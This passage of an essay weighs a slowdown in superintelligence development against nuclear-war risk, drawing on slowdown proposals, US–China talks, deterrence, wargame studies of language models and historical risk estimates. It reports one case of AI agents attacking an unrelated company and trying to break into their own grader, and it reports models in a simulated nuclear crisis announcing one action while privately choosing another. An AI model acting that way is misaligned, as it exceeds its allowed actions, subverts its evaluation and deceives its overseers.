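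A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the same article argued that the answer depends on how large the risk from AI is. If it is about 1%, nearly everyone would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals are "deranged", and if it is 50% or more, nearly everyone would support them. A rough calculation supports this for people who care only about the 8 billion people alive today. Suppose that enforcing a halt carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, which is 200 million expected deaths. If the halt removes a 1% risk of extinction, it saves 80 million expected lives, fewer than the war would be expected to kill. If it cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, it saves 2 billion.

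For people who give moral weight to future generations, the halt may be worthwhile even in the 1% case, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. But this assumes that the halt works. A war over a data centre could destroy the agreement and leave governments racing to build military AI.

### The slower paths proposed in 2026

By 2026 several people closer to the AI industry wanted to slow development without stopping it. The most ambitious plan came from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Vice President JD Vance had read its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would scale up gradually and publish almost everything except the models. Thomas Larsen, who wrote the plan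 with five others, said the most dangerous stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

A decade of delay carries the nuclear risk that Wagner was willing to accept. Axios presents the extra years only as a benefit, because they give society longer to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring. The plan might reduce the nuclear risk if the inspections and the agreement eased tension between the two countries, but a quarrel over suspected cheating could raise it.

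In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. They did not ask for a slowdown now, so any increase in nuclear risk would come only if somebody used the tools.

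In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

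Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight", so he believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Bostrom similarly advises slowing down once there are powerful systems to study, but Amodei wants the slowdown to begin before AGI arrives.

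Amodei worries mainly that delay would make people wait longer for cures and that authoritarian governments might get ahead. At Wagner's rate, a two-year delay would add about a 1% risk of nuclear war. If pacing reduced AI risk by anything like as much as Amodei expects, an added risk of that size would not change his conclusion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks.

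Other supporters of a slowdown considered this far too little. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risk very small. He also thought Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety while staying at the front encourages its competitors to race.

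### The rival who keeps going

The main practical objection to slowing down is that a rival may not. If the United States slows down alone, China could take the lead, and the world would still get superintelligence, but from China and perhaps with fewer precautions. Amodei accepts this objection to a full halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He therefore wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

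One answer is that slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. The companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from leaks and spying. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

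ChinaTalk applies the estimate to two kinds of slowdown. If American companies held new models back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because China is short of chips. Each step forward in AI also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large cut in computing power sets a developer back less than its size suggests.

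Other writers reach similar conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would cost too little to threaten that lead. mtslive's *America First* suggested that the United States might be able to slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can build a frontier model.

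These answers work only for a short slowdown, because two years without any American progress would outlast even the 14-month gap. Lifland therefore thinks the many years of slowdown he proposes would probably need China's agreement. He would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would restart development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

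China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind the United States. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's first essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agreed that China will not accept permanent second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI and offer to drop the threat in return for a slowdown binding both countries.

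Game theory helps to explain when such a deal could hold. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), an opinion column in The New Indian Express, described a model of an AI race between two countries, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how sure each country is that the prize exists. Both countries may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. They may also both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat.

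In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not when its chips are taken away. The column concluded that Amodei relies too heavily on export controls. The model also shows why Yudkowsky gives the objection about rivals so little weight. If whoever builds a superintelligence dies with everyone else, coming first is worth nothing, and the remaining task is to convince the other government of this.

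Even governments that wanted a deal would need a way to check that others were complying. The column pointed out that the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. AI development would be harder to check because, from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering customers' questions.

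Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, told Shapira that the technology needed for verification does not yet exist (*"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, 2026). They expect serious negotiations only after an AI disaster that kills many people. Ord is more hopeful. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they had destroyed nuclear bombers, for example by sawing them in half where the other side could see. He suggests that inspectors, chips that report their location and matched cuts in computing power could serve a similar purpose for AI.

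The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected the countries to compare methods of testing advanced models and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

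These measures do not slow either country down, and Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), neither government put the agreement in writing. If both governments keep to it, it could lower the risk of nuclear war without anyone building a superintelligence first.

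## The case that faster AI makes nuclear war more likely

Wagner and McAleese weighed the nuclear risk of waiting against the AI risk of hurrying, as if the speed of AI development had no effect on the chance of nuclear war. Other writers think it has a large effect. If they are right, faster AI development increases both dangers, at least for a while, rather than trading one for the other.

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt starts with a rough guess. Someone who knows only that powerful AI will disrupt the present peace might think it equally likely to cut the annual risk of nuclear war to a tenth or to multiply it by ten. If the risk is now 0.5% a year, or 4.9% over ten years, the ten-year risk would fall to 0.5% in the good case and rise to 40% in the bad one. The average is about 20%, roughly four times the risk if AI changed nothing.

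Cotton-Barratt expects the bad effects to come first. He uses "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI automates scientific research, so that military technology changes much faster than it does now. He sees two ways a takeoff could end in war. One is fundamental instability, in which the new technology leaves no peaceful arrangement that every nuclear power has an interest in keeping. The other is failure to navigate, in which such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it, perhaps because they misread the situation or hold out for better terms. He thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to prevent, since just making sure that leaders understand their position would help.

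### Losing the ability to strike back

Peace between the nuclear powers depends heavily on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government that can't destroy all of its rival's weapons in one attack has little to gain from striking first. States protect this ability by putting some missiles on submarines, which are hard to find in the ocean, and on trucks, which keep moving.

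AI could weaken a state's second-strike capability by helping an attacker find the weapons the state would use to retaliate. Software can search satellite images, radar data and underwater sound recordings much faster than human analysts. AI could also improve missile defence, for example by telling real warheads from decoys. The effects of these two improvements multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has 200 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, and the attacker's missile defence stops half of the 20 fired back. Ten warheads reach their targets. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 98% and better defence stops three quarters of the rest, only one warhead reaches its target.

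The same arithmetic explains why missile defence alarms a country's rivals even though it looks harmless. A defence that would fail against a full arsenal might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Russia is already developing ways around missile defences, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and hypersonic gliders.

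Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would end mutual deterrence any time soon. One missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities, so an attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at about the same moment, with no chance to rehearse. If it had an independent 95% chance of finding each of 100 launchers, its chance of finding all of them would be about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance would be only 37%.

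Physical obstacles also limit how well AI can find submarines and mobile missiles. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Better software can get more out of a faint recording, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. Defenders can hide truck-mounted missiles in tunnels or among decoys, and can use AI themselves to work out where the attacker is looking.

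The sceptics' case is strong for AI that resembles today's but weaker for a superintelligence that does decades of sensor research in a year or two. The calculation above also assumes that each search is independent, whereas a new sensor that exposed one submarine would probably expose the whole fleet.

The speed of AI progress matters here because countermeasures take a long time to build. A navy needs many years to design and build a new class of submarine. Schwartz and Horowitz note that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500, but only by 2035. The defender can keep up if detection improves gradually, but a sudden leap could leave it exposed before it can respond.

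Fear of such a leap could be dangerous even if the submarines stay hidden. A government that can't rule out a rival's breakthrough may build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or let junior officers fire them without orders from the capital. Each makes retaliation more certain, but the last two also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Attacking before it is too late

War destroys things that both sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever choose it. Cotton-Barratt takes his answer from the political scientist James Fearon, who named the commitment problem as one of the main causes of war. Suppose country A expects to have superintelligence in a year, and country B expects to be helpless afterwards. Both would prefer a deal in which A promises to leave B alone. But B can foresee that nothing will force A to keep the promise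 once B can no longer retaliate, so B may attack while it still can, even if A is sincere.

This is the clearest case of what Cotton-Barratt calls fundamental instability. The danger also starts before the technology exists. If everyone can see that a future weapon would make a first strike succeed, a country that expects to be the target has a reason to act before the weapon is built.

Fearon's other main cause of war is private information. When research speeds up, governments know less about each other's strength. A government may start a war because it believes it has a secret advantage, or because it wrongly believes that its rival is about to get one, which even a rumour of a breakthrough could lead it to believe.

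In 2026, Ord applied this reasoning to the United States and China. He argued that China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons or force a change of regime. He compared this to a missile shield that makes an opponent's arsenal useless. In his view, people who want their own country to develop such a technology first often forget to consider how the other country would respond. The objection applies to Macias, who expected countries guided by AI to gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

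The obvious objection is that attacking a nuclear power is close to suicide while it can still retaliate. Israel could bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 partly because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A frightened government would probably try something smaller than a nuclear strike, such as sabotage or a conventional attack on data centres.

A non-nuclear attack on a rival's AI project can look worthwhile even when a nuclear attack would be irrational. Suppose a government counts the loss from a nuclear war as 100 and thinks domination by its rival would be just as bad. It sees a 30% chance that the rival's AI project will lead to domination, and a 50% chance that bombing the data centres would prevent this. Bombing then avoids an expected loss of 15. If bombing would also bring a loss of 5 from lesser retaliation and a 10% chance of nuclear war, the expected loss from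 bombing is also 15, so the choice is evenly balanced. If the government's estimate of the chance of domination rises to 40%, bombing avoids an expected loss of 20 and looks worthwhile, despite the 10% chance of nuclear war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this danger as a source of stability. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting perhaps with covert cyberattacks and moving to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and hope that the expectation of sabotage will deter every government from trying. To keep an attack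 from growing into a wider war, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance the order in which states would escalate.

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that deterrence threatens punishment after an unmistakable act, while this plan requires a state to attack beforehand, based on what its spies believe about a rival's research. Spies would have as much trouble as treaty inspectors in telling what a data centre is being used for, so a government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. A government that expected sabotage might also bury its data centres or hurry to finish before the attack.

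If the threat did work, it would slow AI development, since no country could openly race to build superintelligence. People who want faster AI therefore can't rely on this kind of deterrence to keep the race peaceful.

Cotton-Barratt prefers to remove the motive for attack. He wants governments to agree early on how to share the power that AI brings, as well as the wealth, because some leaders and institutions value power for its own sake and would not accept money instead. This agreement has the same commitment problem as any other promise from a country about to become unbeatable. The promise would be more believable if the weaker country gained real control over the technology while it could still resist.

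He thinks any lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but finds it hard to name a measure that would achieve one. He is warier of temporary pauses because, like Bostrom, he worries that progress would jump suddenly afterwards, especially if some states kept working in secret. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a shared understanding of their situation.

On this account, how suddenly AI advances matters more than when it does. Rivals might be less frightened by a superintelligence that arrived in 2030 after steady, visible progress than by one that arrived in 2040 after a sudden jump. This counts against the most reckless forms of acceleration, but it doesn't show that every delay makes nuclear war less likely.

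Cotton-Barratt gives no probability for such a war. Even after long thought, he can't say whether nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the biggest danger from AI. He rejects the idea that a nuclear war would at least stop dangerous AI, because he expects most people and most technology to survive, and the surviving powers to be more hostile and more willing to rush.

### Faster crises and false information

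Worries about lost deterrents and preventive wars mainly concern AI that doesn't exist yet. But the chatbots that armed forces already use can mislead governments in a crisis.

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of AI, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

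Their evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others. According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that summarised the story closely, four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said military aircraft were already in the air.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. This second use may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a document that professionals had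 checked. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. An official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

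One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. The officials caught the error in time, and even a boarding might have led only to an angry protest from Beijing. Several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon. The incident is better evidence that AI can push two nuclear powers towards a clash than that it nearly caused a nuclear war.

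A single incident doesn't establish an error rate either, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports the military uses or how many contain serious errors. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Finding out whether AI has made things worse would require comparing its error rate with that of human analysts.

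Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that, according to one of CNN's sources, the chatbot's error was not an isolated case in the intelligence community. Several sources said that young analysts in particular trust these tools too readily. Some veteran officials said that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster.

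Competition between countries adds to that pressure. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make AI available to about 3 million military and civilian staff. Ynetnews reports that officials fear falling behind China. Faster AI development therefore increases the risk partly by giving armed forces new tools before they have learned to check the ones they already have. But governments could require such checks without slowing AI research.

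The same kind of mistake would be far more dangerous in a nuclear alert, because leaders would have only minutes to correct it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) use the case in *Delegating Destruction* to explain automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much. An officer in Petrov's position who had learned to rely on an AI system might report the attack as real. But AI might also make warning systems more accurate, so that the officer would face fewer false alarms.

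### How AI models played a nuclear crisis

Governments might also ask AI what a rival will do next, or how to respond. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how current models reason about such questions by having three of them play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

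In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

The most widely reported result was a figure of 95%. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". Payne gives this figure, which represents 20 of 21 games, for two different things. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals that stopped short of using a weapon against the enemy, such as raising the alert level or staging a demonstration. In 95%, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. Neither figure means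 that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions, or that 95% of games ended in all-out nuclear war.

The figures for each model are lower, because a game counts towards the 95% for tactical use if either side used a weapon:

| Share of the model's games in which it reached each level | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
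| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force, but a random accident built into the game raised it to the maximum.

Threats did little to de-escalate the games. The opponent backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear move, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly.

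The result most relevant to AI races is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. It used them in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of games without one. Against other models, it won 75% of its games with a deadline and lost every game without one. A country that expects its rival to have superintelligence within months also faces a deadline, so a system that seemed cautious in ordinary tests might give aggressive advice when the country most needed caution. Payne warns, however, that he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario.

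The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough territory won. Nobody died, and no leader had a family or a city to lose. In at least one scenario, the rising power, which played the aggressor, was told that its opportunity might not come again. So it is not surprising that the models reasoned about opportunities running out and the need to act early in every game about a rising and a declining power. Their reasoning is weak evidence that a real government would launch a preventive attack.

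The tournament had no human players, so it can't show that AI is more warlike than people. The *New York Post* made that claim in a headline, which AI Frontiers called accurate. An earlier study that Payne cites supports the claim better. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. But that study also measured only behaviour in games. The tournament's 21 games are too few for firm statistics about its three models, which Payne expected newer versions to replace soon.

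Payne is concerned about the influence of language models on decisions that come before a nuclear launch, such as which targets to select and how to read an opponent's moves. He does not suggest that anyone plans to let the models decide on the launch itself. His simulations give governments good reason to test such systems under time pressure before relying on them, but they are not a basis for estimating the probability of a war.

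### Leaving the launch to a machine

There is a precedent for automating part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and states may have reasons to automate more of it. AI Frontiers argues, however, that researchers and policymakers focus too much on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

One reason to automate part of nuclear command is to guarantee retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The officer made the final decision. Some form of the system may still be in use, and the American writers Adam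 Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one of its own. Faster missiles and better submarine tracking would strengthen this argument, because leaders would be less confident that they could order retaliation in time.

The other reason is to make threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect, because it removes the fear of death that might stop a person from launching.

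Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In both versions, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, people would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched it on. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

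| Participants | Effect of automation on belief that Russia would launch | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | "Strongly opposed" to defying it: 20%, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | None (about 39% in both versions) | Support for defying it about 9 percentage points lower |

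Citizens in the 2023 experiment also rated the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 points higher when the system was automated. The ratings given by the members of Parliament did not differ significantly.

It is unclear why the politicians became more willing to back down, since they did not think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate, or that retreating from a machine's threat would be easier to justify to voters. Their later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, states that respondents found automated threats more credible. That was true of the citizens but not of the members of Parliament, who have more influence over what Britain would do.

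The experiment probably makes automated threats look more effective than they would be. Participants knew the system was running, whereas a real government would suspect a bluff. They also answered a questionnaire with nothing at stake, and most members of Parliament would not take part in a real decision. Even so, the results suggest that a leader who believed automation would make an enemy back down might be tempted to accept a higher risk of accidental war.

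Automating the assessment of missile warnings could raise the risk of a mistaken launch enough to outweigh any advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. If the officers on duty recognise 99% of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 0.1% a year. If an automated system recognises only 90%, the chance rises to 1%. A very good system might do better than the officers, but nobody has enough data from real nuclear attacks to test it properly.

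According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described two years later covers military decisions more generally.

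These promises are easy to keep while a country trusts its ability to retaliate, and harder to keep if it starts to doubt that ability. Other countries would also struggle to check them, because software that advises an officer to launch can look much like software that launches by itself. The promises also apply only to the final decision to launch. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and who knows only what an AI system has reported about the attack, is still formally in control. People made every decision about the Chinese ship too, so a rule requiring human control of nuclear launches would not have stopped the false report from reaching them.

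## How likely a nuclear war is

Rushing to build superintelligence to avoid nuclear war makes sense only if nuclear war is fairly likely. The Washington Examiner's *We are closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962* (2026) states a popular view in its title. Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, and the former senator Sam Nunn had already made the comparison with 1962 before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The physicist David Gross estimates the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year.

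The yearly chance of nuclear war matters a great deal for decisions about AI. At 2% a year, waiting ten extra years for superintelligence would mean an 18% chance of nuclear war. In the largest expert study, superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy, gave answers equivalent to about 0.05% a year for a war that kills more than 10 million people, or 0.5% over ten years.

Researchers have tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war from the historical record since 1945, the number of near misses, and people's judgments.

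### The record since 1945

The simplest estimate divides the number of nuclear wars by the number of years since the first one. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counted one war in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. By 2026 the same calculation gave 1.2%. Rodriguez put little weight on this method, because in 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, so it did not have to fear retaliation.

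Leaving out 1945 gives no nuclear wars in 81 years, but that doesn't make the risk zero. The quiet would be more or less surprising depending on the true rate:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.24% | 82% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

A constant risk of 5% a year is therefore very hard to believe, but 2% is not. Someone who first thought 2% and 0.05% equally plausible should now favour the lower figure by about five to one, which still leaves a lot of room for doubt. The risk has also varied over time, and must have been far higher in October 1962 than in a typical month of the 1990s.

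The 81 years without a nuclear war are evidence about how likely one is, although some people object that if a war had ended the world, nobody would be here to count them. That would be a serious problem if nuclear war always killed everyone, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew that a war had happened. Suppose the true risk were 2% a year and one nuclear war in ten left nobody alive. After 81 years, 19% of all possible worlds would have had no war, compared with 21% of those that still had people in them. Because the difference is so small, the record is still nearly as useful as evidence about nuclear war, though it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

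### Near misses

Another method counts the occasions when a nuclear war nearly started and multiplies that count by the chance that each would have led to war. That chance is a guess, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows. For war to follow, Stanislav Petrov would have had to report the attack as real, his superiors would have had to believe him, and the Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch before other sensors showed that no missiles were coming. People who agree on what happened can still estimate these chances very differently. Someone who puts them at 1/2, 1/5 and 1/5 gets a 2% chance of war. Someone who thinks the Soviet leaders were unusually frightened that year might choose 9/10, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives about 22%.

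Rodriguez cites a 2018 list by Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett of eighteen close calls caused by accidents. In 1960, for example, an early-warning system detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Eighteen close calls in 73 years is about one every four years. If each had a 1% chance of starting a war, the yearly risk from such accidents would be about 0.25%. At 10% each, the yearly risk would be about 2.5%, but the chance of getting through all eighteen without a war would have been only 15%.

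Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler built a more detailed model of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia in 2013. Their median estimate of the probability was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain.

Rodriguez noticed that in many of the false alarms, officers looked for other evidence of an attack, found none, and concluded that the equipment had malfunctioned. This is weak evidence that these checks, and not just luck, prevented war. But governments keep recent incidents secret, so the list of false alarms is probably incomplete.

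A nuclear weapon can also come close to exploding without bringing the world close to nuclear war. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through three of its four arming steps. According to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. An explosion could have killed millions but would have started a war only if American leaders had mistaken it for an attack.

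### What experts expect

Forecasters can also estimate the probability of each step toward a nuclear war and multiply them. In 2022 J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist at the think tank New America, put the chance of conventional fighting between Russia and NATO within a year at 5%, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%, which makes the chance of both 1.25%. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, had estimated 0.8%. Scoblic doubted that anyone could make such a forecast reliably, because no war between nuclear-armed enemies has ever gone nuclear.

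Two years later, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest attempt to collect such judgements, a survey of 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median participant spent nine hours on two rounds of questions, one between March and May 2024 and the other between June and August. A separate sample of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

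| Group | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% |

The last column gives the risk per year, assuming it is spread evenly over about 21 years. Wagner's guess of 0.5% a year matches the public's median and is about twice the experts' median. But the experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers runs from about 0.05% to about 1% a year.

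Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are clearly more trustworthy. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who already think nuclear war is likely may be more drawn to careers in preventing it. Superforecasters have better records, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. In a 2005 survey, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack happened, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because events with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five.

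Participants who gave high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited the long success of deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

### The most dangerous paths

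The participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly, giving substantial shares to conflicts on the Korean peninsula and between India and Pakistan, China and the United States, and Israel and Iran.

Williams and colleagues then asked how likely various events were to happen before 2030, and how much each would change the forecast for 2045. In the table, "fighting" means conflict between the two sides that causes at least 500 deaths.

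| Event before 2030 | Chance (experts) | Effect on risk (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Effect on risk (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | × 4 | 0.5% | × 6.7 |
| Nuclear launch after a false alarm | 1.3% | × 3 | 0.1% | × 3 |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | × 3 | 5.5% | × 1.9 |
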